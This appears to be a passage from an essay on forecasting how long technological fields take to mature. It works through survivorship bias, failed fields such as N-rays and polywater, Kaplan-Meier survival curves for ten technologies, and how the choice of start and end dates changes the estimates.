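Someone who has already seen the data can choose a threshold that gives the answer they want. For US airlines, a threshold of 0.15 per million puts maturity in 1993, a maturation time of 90 years. A threshold of 0.1 gives 95 years, and 0.05 gives 99 years because 2002 had no fatal accidents. All three thresholds are reasonable, so readers couldn't tell from the threshold alone whether it was chosen after seeing the data. A better method is to derive the level from what users need, as Curtiss-Wright did in 1943 when it asked how many crashes the expected traffic would produce. Hayes repeats the exercise for 2012 and finds that the safety level of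 1950 would have meant perhaps 1,000 fatal accidents a year.

A rate can also look low because it leaves out the difficult cases. Three counts for 2025 show how much this matters:

- Airbus covers western-built jets with more than 40 seats and counts three fatal accidents, or 0.09 per million flights. It leaves out the Air India crash that killed 260 people in June, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the rate to 0.11.
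- ICAO's figure, as Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025* quotes it, is also 0.11, from four fatal accidents.
- IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes turboprops and counts eight, or about 0.21 per million flights.

Whether the field meets a threshold of 0.1 therefore depends on which operators are counted. Leaving some out usually makes the field look safer, because the operators who keep good records tend to be the safer ones. The Flight Safety Foundation calculates accident rates only for western-built jets because it lacks reliable flight data for eastern-built ones. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.32 for all airlines. For 1977 to 1986, *Airline Safety* puts the risk of death on the established US domestic airlines at about one in 11 million flights, but finds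 that the jet airlines founded after deregulation held back the country's improvement.

The standard can also rise as the field improves. IATA and Airbus both state a goal of zero accidents, which is a sensible aim but can never produce a maturity date, because no number of safe flights proves that the next one will be safe. A standard set relative to the current failure rate has the same problem. Suppose a field counts as mature once its failure rate falls to a tenth of today's, and the rate halves every ten years. The field meets that standard in about 33 years, but by then people are used to the lower rate and want another tenfold improvement.

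A forecaster needs a fixed level of reliability, recorded with the year and the traffic it assumes, even though regulators are right to keep raising their standards. A threshold of 10 fatal crashes per million flights might have seemed strict to Curtiss-Wright in 1943, but with today's traffic it would allow one nearly every day.

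## Including the fields that failed

Aeroplanes are an attractive case to study because they succeeded, but airships became a business first. The German company DELAG began carrying paying passengers by airship in 1910, four years before the first aeroplane airline, and in the 1930s Zeppelins crossed the Atlantic on a timetable. Passenger airships all but vanished after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Someone asking today how long air travel took to become dependable will measure aeroplanes, although an investor in 1910 could sensibly have bet on airships.

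Historians mostly write about fields that mattered, so a list drawn from memory or from published histories suffers from survivorship bias and includes few fields that died or stalled. Eight of Snodin and Kinniment's ten technologies became self-sustaining, but that is not a good reason to expect 80% of new fields to do so. Snodin says they struggled to identify fields that had made some progress and then stalled. The two failures they did include, atomically precise manufacturing and a programme for reversing ageing, probably came to mind because of the futurist communities they knew. Snodin adds that such communities may favour very ambitious technologies that mainstream scientists reject. Rejection by mainstream scientists was one of the two obvious differences between their failures and their successes (the other was a lack of prototypes), but that difference may only reflect where they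 looked.

Muehlhauser had a similar problem, because he found his candidates partly in collections of philanthropy's successes. He concluded that the obvious ways of building a field, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. But the backers of failed fields pay for workshops too, so successful fields would have them even if they made no difference. To learn whether workshops help, he would need to know how many fields had them and failed anyway. He does say that the early funders of bioethics, who spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million, "got lucky" in how much they changed.

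### Refuted, marginal and unfinished fields

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, reported a new kind of radiation that slightly brightened a faint spark. He called it N-rays, and more than a hundred scientists published about 300 papers on it. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, removed the prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenters kept reporting the spectrum. Interest outside France collapsed almost at once.

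Polywater lasted longer. In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin found that water condensed in hair-thin tubes seemed thicker than ordinary water and harder to freeze or boil. Boris Deryagin's laboratory in Moscow took up the work, and Western laboratories joined in later that decade. By 1973 even Deryagin accepted that impurities explained the results. In 1969 there was good reason to list polywater among promising fields, though no one would list it among important fields today. Most physicists would also call cold fusion a failed field, though a few people still work on it.

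Marginal fields have no such ending. Cryonics began in the 1960s, and half a century later companies had preserved only about 250 people, by Muehlhauser's account. Molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom, has had a small group of advocates since the mid-1980s. When the US government started its national nanotechnology programme, it largely left Drexler out and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology.

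Muehlhauser suspects that advocates of both fields made enemies of the scientists they most needed. They courted the public early and were dismissive of cryobiologists and chemists, some of whom wrongly believed that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. According to a history by a cryonicist, cryobiologists called the cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, and changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep them out. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser warns that this source may be biased, and that both fields may have grown slowly only because it is doubtful that people can be revived or assemblers built.

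The reason these fields progressed slowly matters to a forecaster. If hostility held them back, they could have matured under better conditions, and their slow progress is evidence about how long ambitious fields take. If the technology can't work, they should be classed with polywater as failed fields.

A field that has not yet matured can still be healthy. Fusion power has no commercial plant yet, so if the first such plant marks maturity, its maturation time must be longer than its present age. Leaving fusion out of the average makes fields appear to mature faster than they do. Classifying it as failed has the same effect, because the average includes only fields that matured.

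### What deaths do to the average

Suppose 100 fields begin in the same year. Each year after that, 3% of the fields that are still immature reach maturity and 4% die. Real fields rarely mature in their first year, but constant rates keep the arithmetic simple.

In the first year 3 fields mature and 4 die, which leaves 93. In the second year 3% of those 93 mature, or 2.79. The number of fields that ever mature is therefore

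3 + 3 × 0.93 + 3 × 0.93² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.93) = 3 / 0.07 ≈ 43

If an event has the same probability *p* of happening each year, the average wait for it is 1/*p* years. Every year 7% of the remaining fields either mature or die, so the average field does one or the other after 1 / 0.07 ≈ 14 years. The ratio of fields maturing to fields dying is 3 to 4 every year, so the average is about 14 years for both groups.

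If someone keeps every field alive, the 4% no longer applies. Only the 3% yearly chance of maturing remains, so the average wait is 1 / 0.03 ≈ 33 years.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that a field founded today will ever mature? | 43% |
| How long did the fields in the history books take? | 14 years on average |
| How long must a funder who never gives up expect to wait? | 33 years on average |

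A funder who plans on the 14 years given in the history books will underestimate the time to maturity by 19 years. Every field had the same 3% chance of maturing each year, but the fields in the history books look quick because a field that needed 40 years to mature had usually died first.

Making the world harsher makes the successes look faster:

| Share of immature fields that die each year | Share that ever mature | Average time of those that matured | Average time if kept alive |
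|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 33 years | 33 years |
| 2% | 60% | 20 years | 33 years |
| 4% | 43% | 14 years | 33 years |
| 8% | 27% | 9 years | 33 years |

Cultured meat, the slowest success in Snodin and Kinniment's data, could have faded away around 2010. The average time of their successful fields would then have fallen from 23.5 years to 17.9. The median would have fallen only from 18 to 17, which is a reason to prefer medians in small samples.

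The 33-year figure assumes that the fields that died would otherwise have gone on maturing at 3% a year, which no historical record can check. Polywater, for one, would never have matured. At the opposite extreme, every field that died might have had an impossible goal. The records would then look exactly the same, with 43 fields maturing after 14 years on average and 57 dying. In that case, even if funders had kept all 100 going, only those 43 would have matured, on the same dates.

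The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts for a field that has lasted 15 years without maturing. If the dead fields were as promising as the rest, it will mature eventually and needs another 33 years on average. If the dead fields were hopeless, about 14 of the 43 workable fields are still immature at that age, along with the 57 hopeless ones, so the chance that this field will ever mature is only 20%. A forecaster can narrow the gap by finding out why each dead field died. Running out of money is evidence for the first assumption, and failing a decisive experiment is evidence for the second.

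### Famous fields and young fields

Choosing well-known fields distorts the average in the other direction, towards longer times. Snodin and Kinniment favoured relatively large fields, partly because data on them were easier to find, and Snodin suspects that big fields take particularly long to become self-sustaining. Journalists and historians also have more years to write about a field that struggles for decades.

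Suppose half of all successful fields take 10 years to mature and half take 40, so the true average is 25. If a field's chance of coming to mind is proportional to the years it took, the slow fields turn up four times as often as the quick ones. The average of the list is then (10 + 4 × 40) / 5 = 34 years, so a list from memory overstates the time because slow successes are famous. It also understates the time because most slow fields died and are missing from the list. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

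Recent fields distort the average again, because only the quick ones have had time to mature. Applying the rates of 3% and 4% to fields of different ages gives these results:

| Founded | Share that has matured so far | Average time those fields took |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ago | 22% | 4.9 years |
| 20 years ago | 33% | 8.2 years |
| 40 years ago | 41% | 12.0 years |
| Long ago | 43% | 14.3 years |

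The same rates produced every row, but anyone who compared the rows without knowing how they arose would conclude that science was speeding up. Snodin and Kinniment generally favoured recent fields, so their quicker cases deserve some suspicion. A simple precaution is to use only fields founded long enough ago that nearly all have either matured or died. At these rates, about 5% of fields would have done neither after 40 years.

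### Samples from lists made at the time

Forecasters can avoid overlooking failures by sampling from a list written before the outcomes were known and following up every item on it.

The best-known list of this kind is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It names 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one independently, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that came true to 5 for a baffling one. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, an item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items met this standard.

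The highest-rated items included business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. The lowest-rated included human hibernation, for which Kahn and Wiener had two entries, and mining and excavation with nuclear explosives. The judges disagreed most about vague items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also said they weren't trying to predict the future, but Muehlhauser thinks they did expect 90–95 of the 100 to happen. His evidence is that they gave odds as high as five to one, or 83%, to some items on a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the items on the main list were likelier still.

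The gap between 90% and 45% widens when converted to average waiting times. If every item had the same chance of arriving each year, 90% arriving within 33 years would imply a yearly chance of 6.7% and an average wait of 15 years, while 45% would imply 1.8% and 56 years. This again assumes that every item was possible, which human hibernation may not be.

The results also varied by area. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* sorts the items into nine areas and gives computers and communication a success rate of about 80%. None of the other eight, which include health, transport, defence and aerospace, did better than 50%. Over 33 years, these rates imply a yearly chance of success of 4.8% for computers and communication and at most 2.1% for the other areas. Albright recommends looking for areas where falling costs and rising capabilities keep reinforcing each other,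 as they did in computing. A forecaster who pooled all nine areas would be too pessimistic about a computing technology and too optimistic about nearly everything else.

RAND, the Californian research organisation, produced an earlier list. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) sent four rounds of questionnaires to six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. After each round they told the panellists what the others had answered, so they could reconsider without arguing face to face. Of the 82 participants, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. For most of the technologies, the panels estimated the year by which the technology had an even chance of arriving, so the list gives forecast dates as well as topics.

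No panel of judges like Albright's has produced hit rates for these forecasts. In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) lists 13 forecasts that were on target and 5 big misses, from what he calls a cursory review. Comparing his examples with the original report gives a rough hit rate for the science panel of 13 out of 19, or 68%. All 13 successes are among the first 19 items on that panel's list, the developments expected by 2000. Those 19 also include three of the misses, which are fusion power (expected in 1986), limited control of the weather (1990), and general immunisation against bacteria and viruses (1994). Gordon leaves the other three ungraded, among them mining the ocean floor.

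The true rate is probably lower, because Gordon was grading his own study and ignored the dates. He counts automated translation as a success, for example, but the forecast was that translating machines would be helping worldwide communication by 1984, two decades before free online translation became common.

The space panel was accurate as long as it was describing programmes that already had budgets. It expected a crewed lunar landing between 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. Gordon and Helmer's summaries also include a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984. By 2000 they add propellant factories on the Moon, astronauts on Mars, permanent unmanned stations on Mars and commercial travel by ballistic rocket. None of these six had happened by 2000. The population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, a billion too few. Bauman (2020), in *How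 Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, notes that the panel's forecast of 8 billion for 2100 was nearly correct for 2020.

Other reviews also report very different success rates. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were coming true. Experts did little better than anyone else. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* gives an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, and forecasts about information technologies were again more accurate than those about physical ones.

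| Forecast | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Under 50% fulfilled or on the way | Wise |
| Kahn and Wiener, all 100 items | About 45% | Eight experts |
| Kahn and Wiener, computers and communication | About 80% | Eight experts |
| Kahn and Wiener, each of the other eight areas | 50% or less | Eight experts |
| Gordon and Helmer, science items expected by 2000 | 68%, ignoring dates | Gordon, one of the forecasters |
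| Gordon and Helmer, six later space items | 0% | Comparison with the historical record |
| Military technologies, from the 1990s to 2020 | Average score of 0.76 | Expert assessors |

These figures are not maturation rates. Most of the items are products or capabilities, so a forecaster would have to work out which field each belonged to, when that field began and whether it met the chosen maturity criterion. An innovation can also fail while its field grows, as Drexler's assemblers did in nanotechnology.

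Old lists are biased toward what seemed exciting at the time. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had announced. Only four had sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies the magazine had not predicted also did. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their method couldn't uncover unexpected breakthroughs. A sample from such lists will therefore include failures but omit some successes, so the share that matured may be too low.

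Lists made years apart can also miss short-lived fields. N-rays flourished for about two years, so a survey of physics made once a decade would have had roughly a one in five chance of including them. Polywater lasted about a decade and would have been hard to miss. Annual sources, such as conference programmes or the subject headings of an abstracting journal, include more of the fields that died early. They also include fields that nobody thought exciting, so they are a better source than futurists' predictions, though they take more work to use.

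### If nobody will let the field die

Someone forecasting AI alignment might object that the fate of fields that lost their funding is irrelevant. On this view, companies and governments will keep paying for alignment research for as long as they build AI systems, because they will want those systems to behave as intended.

The objection is right that a field protected from dying doesn't face the 43% risk, at least if the problem can be solved. But accepting the objection makes the forecast longer. The 14-year average comes from successful fields in a world where slow fields die, whereas a protected field can be slow and still survive. In the example, the figure for a protected field is 33 years. The typical time of successful fields therefore doesn't apply to a field whose survival is assumed to be guaranteed.

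Continued support also doesn't show that a field can succeed. Muehlhauser reports that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology survived largely because of philanthropists, and neither has matured. When money is guaranteed, survival isn't evidence of progress, since a hopeless line of research would survive too, and observers would have to judge the field by its results.

Protection could even slow a field down if it covers every project in it. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation criticising how conservatives were trying to influence American law. He argued, for instance, that their public-interest law firms were organised by region and depended on local businesses, which dropped their principles when profits were at stake. Many conservative foundations withdrew money from the activities he criticised, and by the 1990s they were funding organisations that followed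 his advice. Muehlhauser credits this change with much of the movement's later success.

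## Calculating with fields that have not yet matured

Most collections of past fields include some that are still immature, such as fusion power, if maturity means a working power plant. Statisticians call these cases censored, because we know only that their maturation times exceed their present ages. Leaving them out, or entering their present ages as their maturation times, makes fields seem to mature faster than they do. The better method is to count each field for as long as someone has observed it, which is how medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The ten technology fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied are few enough to work through by hand.

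### The ten fields

Snodin and Kinniment wanted fields like those a forecaster might ask about today, so they chose important, ambitious technologies with a clear definition, a recognisable end-point and an academic field behind them. They also collected data on reusable spaceflight but left it out because most of its development took place outside academia (*Overview*).

In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment give a year for each success and the reason for choosing it. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, and 5 to 6 hours on each of the two they already knew well. Most of their material came from Wikipedia, web searches and skimmed papers or books, all in English.

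| Field | Became self-sustaining | Reason for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted to having fusion programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | The first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* |
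| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | A US funding initiative, and several groups at work |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | A way to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Cultured meat | 2013 | The public tasting of a hamburger |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Not yet | |
| Reversing ageing | Not yet | |

The eight successes took between 5 years (genetic circuits) and 63 years (cultured meat), counted from the first deliberate work on each technology. The other six took 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26 years. DNA nanotechnology took 19 years, from Seeman's 1982 paper on DNA lattices to 2001. By the same count, the two unfinished fields were 31 and 40 years old.

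Some of these years are less certain than they look in the table. Kinniment was unsure about fusion and chose 1955 partly because it fell about halfway between a false report of success in 1951 and the declassification of the research in 1958. She dated seven of the eight successes, and Snodin dated only DNA nanotechnology. That helps keep the dates consistent, but any habit of hers, such as preferring a dramatic event to a gradual change, affects nearly all of them.

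Snodin worried about bias because the person choosing the year for each field had already recorded its 29 factors. *Overview* describes the choice of years as the step needing "the most subjective judgement" and says the factor data often helped. Snodin tested for bias by checking how well the number of factors present in one year predicted whether a field became self-sustaining up to 30 years earlier or later. The fit jumped when both came from the same year. Real turning points could explain this, because an event such as the 2013 tasting may have changed several things at once. Snodin still found the jump a bit suspicious and called the test inconclusive.

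### Building the curve by hand

A survival curve shows the estimated share of fields that are still not mature at each age. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to estimate one from incomplete data in 1958. At each age when a field matures, the forecaster counts the fields that had reached that age without maturing and works out what fraction of them stayed immature. Multiplying these fractions together gives the curve:

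S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here *n* is the number of fields known to be still immature just before a given age, *d* is the number that matured at that age, and the product includes every age up to *t* at which a field matured.

| Age | Fields still waiting | Matured at this age | Fraction still immature | Share not yet mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.7 |
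| 17 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 0.3 |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three fields had still not matured after age 26. Observation of two of them stopped at ages 31 and 40, so only one was left at 63. The curve doesn't drop at 31 or 40 because neither field had matured. Each counts as not yet matured until its observation stops.

The average maturation time is the area under the curve. Multiplying the length of each flat stretch by its height gives

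5 × 1 + 11 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.5 + 37 × 0.3 = 31.4 years

Snodin reports the same figure, rounded to 31. The eight fields that matured took 23.5 years on average, and counting the ages of the two that have not matured as maturation times raises the average to 25.9. The median changes little, from 18 for the matured fields alone to 19, the age at which the curve reaches one half.

Another way to get 31.4 shows where the extra years come from. Each field starts with a weight of 0.1. When observation of the field aged 31 stops, its weight passes in equal parts to the two fields still waiting, which then have 0.15 each. When observation of the field aged 40 stops, its 0.15 passes to cultured meat, the only one left. Cultured meat therefore ends up with a weight of 0.3, and the average is

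0.1 × (5 + 16 + 16 + 17 + 19 + 26 + 26) + 0.3 × 63 = 12.5 + 18.9 = 31.4 years

So 60% of the average comes from one field, and its start is one of the vaguer dates in the data. *Clean Meat*, a set of rough notes by Kinniment, describes Willem van Eelen's early efforts as on-and-off practical work from around the 1950s. Van Eelen was a practising doctor who never worked on the project full-time, and Kinniment wasn't sure whether he had published anything at that stage.

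### Allowing for a field's present age

Someone forecasting a field that is still immature at ten years old should compare it only with fields that were also immature at that age. Subtracting 10 from the average of 31.4 years, to predict another 21, is a mistake because that average includes genetic circuits, which matured after five years.

The curve makes this easy. The chance that a field of age *a* matures within the next *k* years is

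1 − S(a + k) / S(a)

S(10) is 0.9 and S(20) is 0.5, so a field aged 10 has a chance of 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44%, of maturing within ten more years. This matches the counts, since four of the nine fields that were immature at age 10 had matured by age 20. The average number of years left until maturity is the area under the curve beyond the field's present age, divided by the height of the curve at that age.

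| Age now | Share not mature now | Share not mature ten years later | Chance of maturing within ten years | Average years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10% | 31.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% | 29.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 44% | 24.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% | 28.2 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% | 33.0 |
| 55 | 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 8.0 |

For a field aged 20, subtraction gives 11 years left, while the curve gives 28. A field's expected wait can grow as it ages because its age is evidence of whether it is quick or slow to mature. The quick fields have matured by 20, so one that hasn't is probably slow. Subtracting from the median is even worse. For a field aged 10, it gives 18 − 10 = 8 years, but the curve for such fields doesn't fall by half until age 26, which is 16 years away.

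A forecaster can also observe factors other than age. Snodin tentatively suggests that a field with fewer than 13 of the 29 factors is unlikely to become self-sustaining in the next year, while one with more than 20 is potentially quite likely to. All eight successes had an early prototype by the time they became self-sustaining. Most had practical designs, and rich or powerful people who wanted the technology. A prestigious advocate, competition between countries and public fascination were often missing. These patterns rest on only eight cases, and Snodin would trust a high count much less if a field had held it for years without becoming self-sustaining. Snodin proposes a forecast that combines age with the factors, to be tested on other fields, but Kinniment and Snodin did not build one.

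### Where the curve misleads

Some entries in the age table are absurd. They give a field aged 5 or 30 a zero chance of maturing in the next decade, and a field aged 55 a 100% chance. The zeros appear because no field in the sample matured between ages 5 and 16 or between 26 and 63, so the curve is flat at those ages.

The evidence behind the zero for a 30-year-old field is especially thin. Three fields were immature at 30, but observation of one stopped a year later, so only two went through the whole decade. If each had a chance *p* of maturing in that time, the chance that neither did would be (1 − p)², which falls to 5% only when *p* is 78%, so the data can't rule out a chance as high as that.

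The certainty at the other end arises because the field with the longest record happened to succeed. Had cultured meat faded away after 2010, when its future was in doubt, its record would have ended at about 60 years without success. The curve would then have stayed at 0.3, and the average would have had no finite value. Snodin points out that a field surely has some chance of taking more than 65 years, although the curve gives it none. The report's statement that there is a 90% probability of becoming self-sustaining by 63 years can also mislead. It doesn't mean that a tenth of fields take longer, because the estimated share that has matured jumps from 70% to 100% at 63 years.

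One remedy is to add up the years each field went without maturing, which gives 259 field-years. Dividing the number of fields that matured by this total gives a yearly chance of maturing.

| Age of field | Field-years of waiting | Fields that matured | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | 140 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 15 to 26 | 63 | 6 | 9.5% |
| Over 26 | 56 | 1 | 1.8% |

With these rates, a field aged 10 has a 42% chance of maturing within ten years, close to the 44% from the curve. A field aged 30 has about a 16% chance instead of zero. This is more believable, but it comes from a single success, cultured meat, and the data are compatible with anything from under 1% to more than 60%. The boundaries at 15 and 26 were also easy to draw after seeing where the successes fell, so the 9.5% rate is probably too high for new fields between those ages.

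Even in the middle, where most of the successes are, the curve is uncertain. No observation stopped before age 19, so the curve there is simply the share of ten fields that were still immature, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.5 ± 0.31

or from about 0.2 to 0.8. The same formula for the 44%, which is four fields out of nine, gives a range from 12% to 77%. A forecaster who quotes 44% without the range is claiming to know far more than nine fields can show.

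These intervals are also too narrow, because they account only for the chance variation in drawing ten fields at random from a larger population, and Snodin and Kinniment did not choose their fields that way. Snodin warns that the curve is definitely not a forecast for a "typical" field.

### Failure as a separate outcome

The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that an unfinished field will mature later, at the same rate as other fields that reached its age. In the curve for the ten fields, all of them eventually mature. The assumption is reasonable if the unfinished fields are just slow. If they have failed, the calculation instead estimates how long fields would take to mature if none could fail.

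To allow for failure, the forecaster records maturing and failing as separate outcomes. Suppose both unfinished fields failed, one at age 31 and the other at 40. By age 26, 70% of the fields have matured and 30% are still waiting. The two failures each account for 10% of the fields, and cultured meat, which matures at 63, is the last 10%. The share that ever matures is 70% + 10% = 80%, and the other 20% have no maturation time.

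The forecaster may believe that only one of the two fields has failed. If it is the one aged 40, the field aged 31 is still censored, and half its weight goes to the field aged 40. The field aged 40 then has 0.15 of the total weight when it fails, so the share that matures is 85%.

| Status of the unfinished fields | Share of fields that ever mature |
|---|---|
| Both are still on their way | 100% |
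| Only the field aged 31 has failed | 90% |
| Only the field aged 40 has failed | 85% |
| Both have failed | 80% |

Allowing for failure lowers the estimated chance of maturing more for an old field than for a young one. Seven of the nine fields still immature at age 10 later matured, so if the other two have failed, a field at that age has a 78% chance of ever maturing. The chance falls to 60% at age 20 and 33% at age 30. The ordinary curve gives 100% at every age. Both calculations give a field still immature at age 10 a 44% chance of maturing in the next ten years, because neither failure happened before age 20.

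Deciding whether a field has failed requires evidence beyond the curve. Five more years without success would not change the curve, because it is flat from 26 to 63 wherever in that stretch the two records stop. Snodin and Kinniment mark both fields as "Never Established", which could describe either a slow field or a failed one. For atomically precise manufacturing, Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, found little consensus about whether it is feasible or "when, if ever" anyone might develop it. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, still place it in its early stages and find no unified discipline behind it, with older, speculative papers dominating much of the literature. A very slow field would look like this, and so would a failed one that people haven't given up on.

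There is some reason to lean towards predicting that the two unfinished fields will fail. Both have had more than $1 million a year of risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, so a complete lack of money doesn't explain their slowness. The ordinary curve's estimate of what will happen to them rests only on cultured meat, the one field that matured after age 26. Cultured meat had a prototype and no pushback from mainstream scientists when it became self-sustaining. Neither unfinished field had those advantages in 2020, so it is generous to treat them as equally promising.

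The 80% figure also depends on how many stalled fields Snodin and Kinniment found. If they had found six more, all aged 40 and all failures, the share that ever matures would drop to 8 out of 16, or 50%. Fifteen fields would have been immature at age 10, and four of those would have matured by 20, so a ten-year-old immature field's chance of maturing by 20 would be 27% instead of 44%. The successful fields would still have taken an average of 23.5 years to mature.

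## How far the choice of dates moves the answer

Adding failed fields to a sample changes the forecast, and so does choosing different dates. Quantum computing, fusion power, RNA vaccines and AI have well-known histories that show how much the choice of dates matters.

### Four fields, two starts, three ends

For each field, the table lists an early and a late founding event that a reasonable person could defend, and the year in which the field met each of three maturity criteria. A useful product means one that people used because it did a job for them, not because they wanted to study or promote the technology. "Open" means the field had not met the criterion by October 2026.

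| Field | Early start | Late start | Self-sustaining | First useful product | Reliable practical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 1980 | 1994 | 1996 | Open | Open |
| Fusion power | 1934 | 1951 | 1955 | Open | Open |
| RNA vaccines | 1961 | 1990 | 2005 | 2020 | 2021 |
| AI | 1943 | 1956 | 1956 | 1980 | Open |

The years in the self-sustaining column are the ones Snodin and Kinniment chose.

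Quantum computing can be dated from 1980, when the physicist Paul Benioff described a theoretical model of a quantum computer. TechTarget's *The history of quantum computing* also puts the first proposals in the 1980s, when the aim was to improve simulations in physics. The later starting point is Shor's factoring method of 1994. Physics World (2025) counts about 400 competing companies, but GESDA, a Geneva foundation that follows emerging science, finds only a few applications that particularly suit a quantum computer and no agreement on which kind of hardware will lead to a large machine that can correct its own errors. Companies do sell access to their machines, so someone who accepts any sale as a useful product could give a date for the first one. A stricter test would count only sales to customers who would be worse off with an ordinary computer, and there are probably very few of them.

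For fusion power, the early start is the first direct demonstration of fusion in a laboratory. EUROfusion's *History of Fusion* describes how Ernest Rutherford and his student Mark Oliphant made nuclei of heavy hydrogen react with each other in 1934. They were studying the atom rather than designing a power station, so this start is generous, as McCulloch and Pitts's paper is for AI. The late start is the false report of 1951, after which several governments assumed that a race had begun. Both practical cells are open because World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power* calls the engineering challenges "so far unresolved".

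Fusion research also shows how mismatched dates can put a field's milestones in the wrong order. Governments kept most of the research secret until 1958, so someone who thinks a field begins when its members can read one another's work might date the founding to that year, three years after the field became self-sustaining.

Biocompare's *mRNA Vaccine Development Timeline* starts in 1961, with François Jacob and Jacques Monod's work on how messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions from DNA to the machinery that makes proteins. The timeline is a reply to people who worried that the Covid-19 vaccines had come too quickly, and an early start suits that purpose. A later possible start is 1990, when researchers injected mRNA into mouse muscle and the cells made the protein it coded for. Snodin and Kinniment say that a strong result in mRNA delivery in the early 1990s started research on RNA medicines.

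The first RNA vaccines reached the public in December 2020, after trials had measured an efficacy of about 95% against symptomatic Covid-19. In 2021 ordinary clinics were giving them on a large scale, and New Atlas reported that hundreds of millions of people had been vaccinated. Only a year separates the first product from reliable output because regulators required a measured success rate before authorising the vaccines. Aviation had no such rule in its early days and took decades to become reliable. A strict judge could still object to 2021 as the date of reliable output, since the 95% applied to one disease and the protection weakened as the virus changed.

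Scientific work took up only part of the 15 years between 2005 and 2020. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, blames part of the delay on how little effort companies put into turning laboratory findings into vaccines they could make at scale. It adds that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who solved the inflammation problem, were better suited to research than to publicising and selling their work. The pandemic then brought in the missing money and effort, and without it the last two dates would probably be later. A forecaster who uses RNA vaccines as a precedent is therefore partly measuring the time until a pandemic created demand for them.

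AI began in 1943 or 1956, depending on which founding date one accepts. In 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation began using a program called R1 to work out which components each customer's order needed. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes R1 as the first successful commercial expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists.

Whether AI has reliable practical output depends on what counts as AI. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how the US government responded to the disappointments of the 1980s by pushing researchers towards benchmarking, in which programs compete for the highest accuracy on a shared set of examples. A benchmark gives a success rate that holds only for cases like its examples. Within that limit, programs that read handwritten postcodes met the criterion of reliable practical output long ago. No comparable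 rate covers the general-purpose systems that most people now mean by AI, so the cell stays open.

Subtracting the starts from the ends gives the maturation times. Each cell has the figure for the late start first.

| Field | Years to self-sustaining | Years to first useful product | Years to reliable practical output | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 2 or 16 | Over 32 or over 46 | Over 32 or over 46 | 2 to over 46 |
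| Fusion power | 4 or 21 | Over 75 or over 92 | Over 75 or over 92 | 4 to over 92 |
| RNA vaccines | 15 or 44 | 30 or 59 | 31 or 60 | 15 to 60 |
| AI | 0 or 13 | 24 or 37 | Over 70 or over 83 | 0 to over 83 |

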